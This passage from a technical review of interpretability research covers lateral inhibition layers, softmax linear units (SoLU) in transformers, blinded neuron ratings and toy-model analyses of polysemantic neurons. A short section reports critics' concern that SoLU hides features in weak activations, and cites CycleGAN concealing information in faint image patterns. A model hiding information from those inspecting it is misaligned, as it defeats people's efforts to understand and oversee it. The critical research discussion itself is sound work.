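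High agreement at the last level is not surprising, because the network has nearly finished sorting the images into digits by then. The main results also include no score for the same network without the inhibition layer, so they don't show that inhibition made it easier to explain. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras measured how faithful the explanations were, but not how many meanings each neuron had. A motif is a combination of several neurons, so agreement could be good even if every neuron in it were polysemantic.

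### Fixed gates that depend on neighbours

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, based their layer on the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. For each neuron, the layer finds the average activity m of the eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then computes two gates. The survival gate S is high when m is near 3/8, and the birth gate B is high when m is near 5/8. Without a normalising term, the output is

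y = (S − B) z + (S + B − 1),

where z is the neuron's ordinary activation, between −1 and 1. If S is 1 and B is 0, the activation passes through unchanged. If both gates are 0, the neuron is fully off at −1, whatever its own activation. If B is 1 and S is 0, the activation changes sign, so a neuron that was off turns on.

Cohen and Gilmore use "lateral inhibition" broadly, since their gates depend on the input to the layer rather than on other neurons in the same layer. The gates respond to how much of a neighbourhood is active rather than to which patterns overlap, so there is no direct reason to expect them to separate two features that share a neuron. Training can't remove the gates because they have no learnable parameters, but it can change the activity that later gates receive.

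The main interpretability test used saliency, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for the correct class. In a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, average saliency was about 13 times higher on the digit than on the background with the gates, and about 3 times higher without them.

Saliency can reflect sensitivity built into the gates rather than what the network has learned to use, as it did in Cohen and Gilmore's fully connected network. The saliency disappeared when they blocked the gradient through the gates, so the maps came entirely from the gates' fixed rule. Accuracy was 85.3% with noise added to the digit and 79.8% with the same amount of noise added to the background. The network therefore relied on the background at least as much as on the digit, although its saliency maps suggested otherwise.

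The convolutional network passed both checks. Blocking the gradient through the gates made its saliency slightly more concentrated on the digit. Its accuracy fell to 60.5% with noise on the digit but was 96.3% with noise in the background. Without the gates, the figures were 74.4% and 67.0%. This is good evidence that the gates made the network as a whole rely more on the digit, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are monosemantic, because a polysemantic neuron could also respond only to pixels on the digit.

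Cohen and Gilmore examined the hidden neurons of the fully connected network, which they arranged in a grid matching the image. Independently trained networks with the gates developed nearly the same activity at the same grid positions, with a correlation of 0.82 in the last hidden layer, while ordinary networks showed almost no such agreement. The gates tied each neuron to a place in the image, but this doesn't establish that each neuron represents one feature. Cohen and Gilmore measured saliency, smoothness and agreement between networks, not the number of meanings per neuron.

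The gates lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by about one percentage point on clean digits and a few points on harder datasets, and the fully connected network's by up to five points. They also slowed training. But they raised the convolutional network's average accuracy on noisy MNIST images from 76.4% to 91.7%. Mixing a blurred copy of the input into each layer's output instead gave up to 90.9%, so most of that benefit doesn't depend on the Game of Life rule. The blur didn't reproduce the concentrated saliency, though. Cohen has applied for a patent on the method, which is another reason to want independent tests.

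### What inhibition adds to other mechanisms

A network that combines several mechanisms may improve for reasons unrelated to inhibition. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added seven mechanisms to small fully connected networks and systematically tested the effect of removing them. Grokking occurs when a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. Leon used two tasks known to produce it. In one, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of certain hidden inputs are on. In the other, the network must classify noisy points from four clusters.

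Leon's inhibition subtracts a fraction of the average activity of all the other neurons:

ℓᵢ = (Σⱼ pⱼ − pᵢ) / (n − 1), aᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ − 0.18 ℓᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the neuron's drive after the other adjustments, and pᵢ is its activity before inhibition. The rule does not depend on which neurons have similar weights. Its inhibition is also weak when activity is sparse. If 12 of 100 neurons have an activity of 1 and the rest are silent, it lowers the drive of each silent neuron by only 0.02.

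Homeostasis, which adjusts each neuron's threshold so that it fires on about 12% of inputs, improved generalization the most and the most consistently. Keeping only the largest weights came second. The other mechanisms, including inhibition, had smaller or less consistent effects. Because these results measure generalization, they don't show whether inhibition made individual neurons more specific. They do suggest that keeping all neurons in use, which is also the purpose of boosting, can help generalization more than having neurons suppress one another.

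## Softmax linear units in transformers

Most of the experiments on competition between neurons described so far used small networks and did not examine what individual neurons respond to. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in much larger networks. They built a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), into transformers of up to about 50 billion parameters, and rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. More neurons had an obvious meaning than in ordinary transformers, and performance hardly changed. But the researchers also found signs that some features were hidden rather than separated.

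### From GeLU to SoLU

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU in their MLP layers. A close approximation is

GeLU(x) = x · sigmoid(1.7x).

The sigmoid runs from 0 to 1 and acts as a gate. A neuron with a large positive drive passes it on almost unchanged, while one with a large negative drive outputs almost nothing. The gate depends only on the neuron's own drive. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with softmax:

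SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The sigmoid gate is closely related to SoLU's softmax gate. Sigmoid(x) equals exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(0)), which is the softmax value of a neuron competing with one other neuron whose pre-activation is always zero. In SoLU, each neuron competes with all the others in its layer. The gates sum to 1, so one can increase only if others decrease. This is a form of divisive inhibition, so it doesn't depend on which neurons have similar weights.

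The table compares the two functions in a layer of four neurons.

| Drives | GeLU output | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.94, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The first two vectors of drives both have length 2. GeLU preserves 97% of the length of the first and 85% of the second, while SoLU preserves 71% and 25%. Under SoLU, a feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over several neurons loses most of it. The last row shows large drives suppressing small ones, although no neuron reaches exactly zero. SoLU's output also grows faster than the drive. If only one neuron has a non-zero drive, doubling that drive from 1 to 2 triples its output, from 0.48 to 1.42. Elhage and colleagues expected these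 properties to discourage superposition because they penalize representing a feature as a combination of neurons.

Neurons compete more strongly in a wide layer. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, one neuron needs a drive of about 8 to keep half its value if all the others have a drive of zero, because each zero adds 1 to the softmax denominator. If the others have a drive of −3, a drive of about 5 is enough. In the largest models, which ran on several processors, neurons competed only within blocks. Informal experiments suggested that this made little difference to performance or interpretability.

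### The loss of performance and the added LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a layer that can't overlap its features can represent fewer of them.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and offset, which the examples below leave out.) The researchers hoped it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. Adding the LayerNorm removed almost the entire penalty.

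"Softmax Linear Units" compares the performance of pairs of models that differed only in the activation function and its LayerNorm. The models ranged from one layer and about 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion. Every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. In most cases the loss differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, on total losses of 1.6 to 3 nats. At 50 billion parameters, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary one 1.01 times its size, a difference that could easily be noise.

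Elhage and colleagues also compared the models on seven benchmarks, including tests of reading, science and general knowledge. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but neither design was better overall. The researchers used the ordinary models' training settings for both, so better settings might have improved the SoLU models. The additional softmax slowed training by less than 1%, and the layers were no wider than in the ordinary models.

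### What LayerNorm restores

SoLU reduces the overall size of the activation vector when a feature is spread over several neurons, but LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on that size. Suppose the drives are (1, 1, 0, 0). Softmax gives each of the first two neurons a gate of 0.37, so SoLU outputs about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). The mean is 0.18 and each entry is 0.18 away from it, so LayerNorm returns (1, 1, −1, −1). If the drives are instead (4, 4, 0, 0), SoLU outputs about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), which is more than five times as large, but LayerNorm still passes (1, 1, −1, −1) to the next layer.

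The denominator of the softmax therefore has no effect on what the model computes. It divides every entry by the same number, and LayerNorm cancels any such division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model trained with x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would be identical except for the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones they interpreted. The inhibition from the softmax therefore changes the activations a researcher examines without changing the input to the next layer.

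Some competition remains. The function x · exp(x) rises steeply, from 2.7 at a drive of 1 to 218 at a drive of 4. LayerNorm then divides both values by a standard deviation that depends mainly on the larger one. Suppose feature A has neuron 4 to itself and feature B is spread over neurons 1 and 2.

| Features present | Drives | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 3.79) | (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) |
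| B only | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| A and B | (1, 1, 0, 4) | (0.04, 0.04, 0, 3.58) | (−0.57, −0.57, −0.60, 1.73) |

Adding B changes the final vector by at most about 0.02 when A is present, but B determines the whole vector when A is absent. Elhage and colleagues suspect that trained SoLU models have two such tiers of features. Features in the first tier are aligned with single neurons and dominate whenever present, while those in the second tier have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. Such a network could still use superposition, as long as it stores the overlapping features in the second tier.

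"Softmax Linear Units" describes the recovery in performance with LayerNorm as moderate but circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis, since the drop disappeared once the network could overlap features again. LayerNorm may have helped partly by correcting the scale of the activations, which was its original purpose.

### The blinded ratings

The main interpretability test compared SoLU models that included the LayerNorm with ordinary models of the same depth, at 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The raters judged 60 random neurons from each model and passed a neuron if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

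In models with 1 to 40 layers, evaluators judged about 35% of the ordinary models' neurons and about 60% of the SoLU models' neurons interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%.

With only 60 neurons per model, chance alone could produce noticeable gaps. If the neurons are independent, the standard error of the difference between two pass rates p₁ and p₂ is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₂(1 − p₂)/60],

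or about 9 percentage points for each of these comparisons. Pooling the four smaller sizes gives 240 neurons of each kind and reduces the error to about 4 points.

| Comparison | Ordinary | SoLU | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical size, 1 to 40 layers | 35% | 60% | 25 | 2.8 |
| All four of those sizes together | 35% | 60% | 25 | 5.7 |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% | 9 | 1.0 |

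The 25-point gap in the smaller models is far too large to be sampling error, but the gap at 64 layers could be. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 26 points, so the data are consistent with no benefit at that size and also with the full 25 points. The data also do not firmly establish that the benefit shrank, because the two gaps differ by 16 points, or 1.6 standard errors. There is better evidence that the SoLU models' own pass rate fell, since 42% is 2.5 standard errors below 60%, although a reader would pick out this comparison only after seeing the results.

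Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in one or two minutes. This can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have made the ordinary model's neurons harder to recognise, yet their pass rate stayed at about a third. The researchers also consider whether something about depth or training weakens SoLU's effect in large models.

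"Softmax Linear Units" includes a test of one 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not the SoLU. Its pass rate was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, which suggests that LayerNorm accounts for some of the improvement. However, that rate is only about 1.4 standard errors from either, so the test can't rule out that LayerNorm alone has no effect or that it produces the whole improvement.

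The standard errors also leave out the differences between raters. All three passed about 60% of SoLU neurons, but the strictest, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, passed only half as many ordinary neurons as the others. The gap between SoLU and ordinary neurons was widest for this rater, and the benefit might therefore be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability. But SoLU also shrinks weak activations, and the snippets showed weaker activations in paler red, so this rater may have objected to fewer SoLU neurons because their weak activations were harder to see.

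### What the readable neurons respond to

The researchers also explored the SoLU models informally. In the early layers, many neurons seem to assemble tokens into words or distinguish between uses of the same token. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Three others each fire on the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans), and none responds to the English word. In the middle layers, they found more abstract neurons, including one that fires on a number only when it is a count of people. Some neurons in the late layers help spell out a word the model has already selected. For example, one fires on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to follow, as in "stragglers".

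Elhage and colleagues did not systematically compare SoLU models with ordinary ones, but they had previously been unable to find most of these features. The difference was greatest in the first MLP layer, where they had made very little progress in any model despite considerable effort.

Some neurons in small models seemed to split into several in larger ones. For instance, separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters replaced a single neuron for hexadecimal numbers. Each of these neurons has one describable meaning, so the number of features that could have their own neurons depends on how finely the network distinguishes between inputs. This makes it hard to say how many neurons would be enough to remove superposition.

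### Features hidden in weak activations

If LayerNorm brings suppressed features back, a neuron should look less specific after LayerNorm than before it, especially when weakly active. Elhage and colleagues checked this by collecting examples across the full activation range of various neurons. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they found many more examples that didn't fit the apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before, mostly at low activations.

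The researchers examined one neuron more closely. It responds to "left" and "right", particularly when these words describe parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after LayerNorm. The team acknowledges that the result may be biased, because the researcher knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, and the study covered only one neuron. But they thought the effect was striking enough to be real.

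The four-neuron example shows how this could mislead a rater. Suppose the first neuron's own feature produces drives of (4, 0, 0, 0), but the neuron also responds to feature B, which produces drives of (1, 1, 0, 0). Before LayerNorm, the neuron's activation is 3.79 for its own feature and 0.37 for B, so its response to B appears one-tenth as strong. After LayerNorm, the values are 1.73 and 1, so the next layer receives a response to B that is more than half as strong. A rater who saw only the strongest activations before LayerNorm would probably judge this neuron monosemantic, even though it is polysemantic.

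The study of "left" and "right" doesn't show that the unrelated activations matter. LayerNorm divides activations by their standard deviation, so when all of them are small, it can enlarge noise as well as useful features. Researchers could tell the two apart by deleting the weak activations and measuring how much the loss rises. Elhage and colleagues suspect that many of the hidden features are essential to the model's performance.

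They later lost confidence in the rating method and now consider clean top examples a poor guide when experimenting with new architectures to create monosemantic neurons. SoLU is particularly likely to clean up only the strongest activations, because it enlarges the difference between strong and weak ones. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore best understood as a rise in the share of neurons with readable strong activations, rather than the share that are monosemantic.

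### Concealment or a net gain

Critics argued that SoLU might make networks look more interpretable by hiding some of their features. If ordinary networks perform well because they store more features than they have neurons, a SoLU network of the same size that performs equally well presumably does the same. A researcher who reads only the interpretable neurons would then miss the extra features. Some critics thought this more dangerous than an opaque model, because people might trust a model that they wrongly believed they understood.

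They compared the problem to CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learned to hide information in its output images as patterns too faint for people to notice. They also worried that researchers who favour methods that produce readable neurons without reducing performance may end up choosing methods that only seem to work because the tests are too weak to detect what the network has hidden.

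Elhage and colleagues had raised much of this already. They described SoLU as a double-edged sword and warned that it could give a false sense of understanding all the features. In its summary, Anthropic also accepts that there is "no free lunch" but calls SoLU a net win, because researchers can understand substantially more neurons than before. Elhage and colleagues also had a practical reason for restoring performance. Training the largest language models costs millions of dollars, so companies would be unlikely to adopt a design that made them spend millions more for the same result.

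Whether SoLU is a net gain depends on what a researcher wants to do. Its readable neurons help in discovering what kinds of features a transformer contains, as the progress with the first MLP layer suggests, but they are much less useful for showing that a model does not represent something, since the missing feature might be in the second tier. Anyone with the model can also look for hidden features in the activations after LayerNorm. But the blinded ratings covered only the activations before LayerNorm, so they don't show whether neurons would still seem more interpretable in the form that the next layer receives.

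### Tests on openly released models

Neel Nanda, one of the main contributors to the SoLU paper, later trained and publicly released small SoLU and GeLU transformers, along with a website that shows the texts on which each neuron fires most strongly. Others could then repeat the comparison. *Studying Learned Features in Language Models*, a list of open research problems, proposes replicating the finding that SoLU neurons are more monosemantic. It also proposes checking whether the softmax denominator and the LayerNorm scale fall into two distinct clusters, which would be a sign of monosemantic features. No one seems to have published a replication of the blinded ratings, but several studies have tested related questions.

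*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) uses model stitching to test whether SoLU and GeLU models contain equally useful information. Stitching connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. In this experiment, the two parts were joined by a linear connection, and only that connection was trained. If the early layers provide what the later ones need, in a form that the connection can translate, the combined model should have a low loss. The researchers used released models with three and four layers and placed the connection after different layers.

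Feeding SoLU layers into a GeLU model always produced a higher loss than feeding GeLU layers into a SoLU model. Both combinations did worse than joining two copies of the GeLU model. Joining two copies of the SoLU model worked best, so SoLU models don't seem harder to stitch in general. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the effective capacity of the hidden layers, and add that ordinary performance tests would not easily reveal such a difference.

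This is some evidence that models can perform equally well without having equally rich internal representations. But a GeLU model might instead do badly with SoLU layers because their information arrives in an unfamiliar form, even if there is no less of it. The models in the larger of the two pairs had only 13 million parameters each, and the study did not measure interpretability.

The released models also let researchers test descriptions of SoLU neurons automatically. In *N2G*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied one of these models, which has six layers. For each neuron, their program takes 10 of the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, removes context that isn't needed to activate it, and masks tokens one at a time to identify those that matter. BERT, another language model, then suggests replacements for those tokens. The program combines all of these examples into a graph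 of the tokens and contexts that make the neuron fire. One neuron, for example, fires on "except" after certain other words.

The researchers tested each graph on the other 10 texts by using it to predict where the neuron would exceed half its maximum activation. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted firings that are real) and recall (the share of real firings that the graph predicts). Perfect predictions score 1. The average F1 over 50 random neurons fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.42 in the last.

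The score could fall in later layers even if the neurons there are no more polysemantic, because the graphs match exact tokens and so suit a neuron that fires on a particular word better than one that represents a broad concept such as software licensing. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to increasingly complex behaviour in later layers, which resembles Elhage and colleagues' explanation for their 64-layer result. The study used only texts with strong activations and did not include a GeLU model, so it doesn't show whether SoLU helped. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to all 18,432 neurons in the same model, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor. It relies on the original paper's claim that SoLU neurons are more interpretable and doesn't test it.

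SoLU has looked less effective in toy models. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, repeated earlier experiments in which a network compresses artificial features and reconstructs them. With ten features and five dimensions, SoLU produced some superposition of every feature, however often the features occurred. GeLU, the function that SoLU was meant to improve on, produced less superposition than ReLU. But these networks apply the activation function to the ten reconstructed outputs, not to the five compressed values. SoLU therefore creates competition between outputs that already stand for separate features, whereas in a transformer it creates competition between hidden neurons that might each have to represent several features. The result doesn't contradict the blinded ratings, but it shows that SoLU fails to prevent superposition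 in at least one setting.

*Minor interpretability exploration 2* tested 20 more activation functions in the same kind of toy model. Small changes to the function sometimes greatly changed the amount of superposition without a corresponding change in loss.

SoLU has not become a standard part of language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that neuron graphs are limited because they work only for SoLU transformers, which are uncommon. Foote and colleagues say that their method also applies to ordinary models, but may describe the neurons in those models less completely. Researchers are still trying to design models that are easier to interpret. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers training methods that make features, weights or attention sparse.

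## Why sparse activity does not guarantee one meaning per neuron

Softmax linear units only discourage superposition, and the added LayerNorm lets some of it return. Researchers at Anthropic also tried to remove superposition completely by training models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to analysing models after training instead.

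### One active neuron at a time

The original plan was to build a model without superposition and accept much worse performance. Even a weak model would have been useful for research if every neuron had one meaning.

Superposition relies on combinations of neurons, so several must be active together. Suppose two neurons both fire on feature A, only the first fires on B, only the second fires on C, and neither fires on D. Each neuron responds to two features, but the next layer can still distinguish all four. A network that allows only one active neuron at a time can't use this code, because A needs both.

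A neuron can have more than one meaning even without superposition, contrary to what the plan assumed. For example, it can fire in exactly the same way on two features, so that the next layer can't tell which is present. This is not superposition under the definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which requires that the features' directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

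Shi and colleagues also point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when the features' directions are perpendicular. For example, if two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. Allowing only one neuron to be active at a time rules this out too. If neurons are still polysemantic under this constraint, the network must be merging features, and the remaining question is why training would favour that.

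### The cross-entropy calculation

Bricken and colleagues describe their experiments only briefly and explain the result with a small calculation. In the calculation, four features, A, B, C and D, are equally likely and never occur together, and each one determines the next token. The model has a single binary neuron and predicts one set of next-token probabilities when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't.

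If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss on a quarter of inputs. On the rest, it spreads its probability evenly over three tokens, which gives a loss of ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

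| Neuron fires on | Loss when firing | Loss when silent | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| A | 0 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A, B and C | 1.10 | 0 | 0.82 |

Language models are trained with this kind of loss, cross-entropy, so Bricken and colleagues expect them to represent many features ambiguously rather than represent a few clearly and ignore the rest. The same reasoning applies to a larger layer with one active neuron per input, because we can consider each neuron separately on the inputs that activate it.

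They stop at this example, but a general formula follows from the definition of entropy. Let F be the feature that is present and Z the pattern of firing neurons. With the best possible predictions, the loss is the uncertainty about F that remains once Z is known. Since F completely determines Z,

loss = H(F) − H(Z),

which is the entropy of the features minus the entropy of the firing pattern. Four equally likely features have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats. A neuron that fires on a quarter of inputs has an entropy of 0.562, which leaves a loss of 0.824. One that fires on half of them has an entropy of 0.693, which leaves 0.693.

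The entropy of the features is fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by raising the entropy of the firing pattern. For a single neuron, this entropy is highest when it fires on half of all inputs. Barlow's efficient coding instead favours detectors that are mostly silent, but it assumes that the whole code preserves the information in the input. One neuron can't preserve all of that information here, so the loss is lowest when its firing is as informative as possible.

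Limiting how often a neuron fires doesn't remove the incentive to merge features. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely features and a neuron may fire on at most 1% of inputs. Firing on ten features instead of one raises the neuron's entropy from 0.008 to 0.056 nats and lowers the loss. The limit only restricts how many inputs activate the neuron, so ten rare features can satisfy it as easily as one common feature.

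In these examples, each feature predicts a different token. If A and B predicted the same token, merging them would not increase the loss, so minimizing the loss would not require the network to separate them.

### Feature frequency and the number of neurons

Under the same formula, giving a feature its own neuron can also produce a lower loss than merging it with another. Suppose A has a probability of 0.7 and the other three features have 0.1 each. A neuron that fires only on A gives a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.44 for one that fires on A and B.

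A neuron that fires on B, C and D gives the same loss as one that fires on A, because its inactivity then indicates A. A penalty on activity would favour the polysemantic neuron, which fires on 30% of inputs instead of 70%. In this case, encouraging sparse activity makes the neuron harder to interpret.

Adding neurons can also remove any advantage of merging features. With three neurons, one can fire on A, one on B and one on C, while all three stay silent on D. Each feature then has its own firing pattern, so the loss is zero and every neuron has one meaning. With two neurons, one can fire on A and the other on B, for a loss of 0.35. No other arrangement has a lower loss, although some polysemantic ones match it.

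These examples allow every neuron to be silent. A k-winners-take-all layer with k = 1 always has an active neuron, so if there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron has to be polysemantic. The loss also affects how many neurons are polysemantic. Suppose there are 100 equally likely features and ten neurons. If nine neurons respond to one feature each and the tenth responds to the other 91, the loss is 4.10. If each neuron responds to ten features, the loss is only 2.30, but every neuron is polysemantic.

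Real neurons aren't limited to on and off, so a network can also use different activation strengths of the same neuron to represent different features. If one neuron had activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four features, the next layer could tell them apart from that neuron alone. The loss could then come as close to zero as desired, even though the neuron would respond to three different features.

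Cross-entropy therefore doesn't always favour polysemantic neurons. It favours them most clearly when neurons are scarce and features are about equally common. Bricken and colleagues had reason to think that neurons are scarce in language models, since they fitted dictionaries of up to 131,072 features to a layer of 512 neurons. But their argument doesn't rule out monosemantic neurons in a much wider layer, such as one in the wide top-k model from *Sparse Transformer*.

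### Squared error has no such preference

The result changes if the four-feature model is trained with squared error. Suppose it has to output 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others. If g features are equally likely, the output with the lowest expected error is 1/g for each, and the squared error is 1 − 1/g. The average error is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5 if the neuron fires only on A and also 0.5 if it fires on A and B, so squared error favors neither option.

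The two losses grow differently with the number of features in a group. Under cross-entropy, a group of g equally likely features adds loss proportional to g ln g. This grows faster than g, so one large group adds more loss than two medium ones. Under squared error, the group adds loss proportional to g − 1, so moving a feature from one group to another doesn't change the total loss unless it empties a group.

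Squared error can even favour a monosemantic neuron if some features matter more than others. If errors on A count double, the loss is 0.5 when the neuron fires on A alone and 0.625 when it fires on A and B. Bricken and colleagues make the same point about unequal importance. They train their sparse autoencoders to minimise squared error, so they expect sparsity to work better in the autoencoders than in the language model.

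According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), sparse autoencoders can also learn polysemantic units when features often occur together, whether or not the features are correlated. For example, two independent features that each appear in half of all inputs are uncorrelated but occur together in a quarter of inputs. The four-feature example can't show this effect because its features never occur together.

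### Equal loss with different neurons

A network's loss doesn't always determine how many of its neurons are monosemantic. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks that had nearly the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

Their main task has 512 artificial features, each present in one input out of 64, so an average input contains eight. A fixed random matrix compresses the features into 64 numbers. The network passes these through a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024 of them, and tries to recover all 512 features. Because the researchers know the true features, they can score each neuron directly:

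r = (largest activation on any one feature) / (sum of activations over all features)

A neuron that responds to one feature at 0.9 and to another at 0.1 scores 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues count a neuron as monosemantic only if it scores above 0.999.

Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was enough to change how many neurons were polysemantic. Networks trained with a low rate had many polysemantic neurons, most of which fired on most features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. All of these networks reached the same loss.

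The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias acts as a threshold that weak interference from other features can't pass. The researchers therefore started every bias near −1. No neuron fires at that point, so there is no gradient to learn from. To start learning, they let the biases decay slowly toward zero until neurons began to fire, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with no noticeable increase in loss.

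An L1 penalty, which adds up the activations, worked about as well at its best setting as the negative starting bias. If the penalty was too strong, the network performed worse, and if it was too weak, more neurons were polysemantic. According to Jermyn and colleagues, the penalty changes which solutions have the lowest loss, while the negative starting bias leaves the loss unchanged and affects which solution training reaches.

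Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. The number kept rising even after there were more neurons than features, when the loss improved little. Some features then had two neurons, which can estimate a feature better than one. With one ReLU neuron, the estimate is zero up to a threshold and then follows a single straight line. A second neuron lets the slope change again, so the network can ignore weak signals and still estimate strong ones accurately.

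Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons, with 33 for 32-dimensional inputs, 65 for 64-dimensional inputs, and 130 for 128-dimensional inputs. Together, these neurons slightly raise the network's estimate of each feature in proportion to how strong the feature seems. This lowers the error because a weak signal might be a real feature, so the best estimate is never exactly zero. Removing all of these neurons would therefore reduce accuracy somewhat.

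Monosemantic neurons also became rarer when more features were present at once. Almost none remained when the average input contained about 128 features, twice its number of dimensions.

The researchers hoped to reduce the computation needed for wide layers by using sparse weights. They removed connections at random and kept the remaining pattern fixed throughout training. Even modest weight sparsity raised the loss so much that a dense layer performed better for the same amount of computation. A pattern chosen during training might work better than a random one.

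These experiments used squared error, which doesn't reward merging in the four-feature example. They show that networks can have monosemantic neurons without a higher loss, but it is unclear whether the same methods would work with cross-entropy. Jermyn and colleagues found similar results when they replaced ReLU with GeLU, but SoLU behaved so differently that they stopped the SoLU experiments without a clear result.

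### Collisions at initialisation

Training can fail to give each feature its own neuron even when there are enough neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that neurons can become polysemantic because of their random starting weights. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

The toy network encodes n features in m hidden neurons, where m ≥ n, and reconstructs them as x′ = ReLU(WWᵀx). Each input contains exactly one feature. The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty.

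At first, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. Reconstruction makes each weight grow in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature has only one neuron left, usually the one to which it had the largest starting weight.

Two features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the one with the smaller weight has to move to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, both can stay, as in the earlier example of two features stored in one dimension. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

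n² / (4m).

With 256 features, the formula gives an expected 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed well with the formula. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

The L1 penalty causes these collisions because it concentrates each feature on one neuron without ensuring that different features are assigned to different neurons, so a single neuron can end up representing several features. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activity can have the same effect.

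The hidden layer in this model has no nonlinearity, which makes it less like the MLP layer of a transformer. A ReLU neuron can't have negative activations, so two features couldn't share it by using opposite signs. The features also never occur together in training, so interference creates no pressure to separate them. Unrelated features in real text sometimes occur together, but perhaps too rarely to make much difference.

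### Whether monosemantic neurons reduce performance

If merging features lowers the loss, suppressing monosemantic neurons might improve a model. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They turned off a neuron for French text in Pythia language models of three sizes. The loss on French rose in all of them, but less in the larger models. This fits their hypothesis, but it would also happen if larger models had more neurons for French and depended less on each one.

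To find monosemantic neurons during training, they score each activation z by its squared distance from the neuron's mean, divided by the variance:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

A high score means the activation is unusual for that neuron, but a neuron that rarely fires can still be polysemantic. For example, a binary neuron that fires on one input in a thousand scores 999 whenever it fires, regardless of how many meanings it has.

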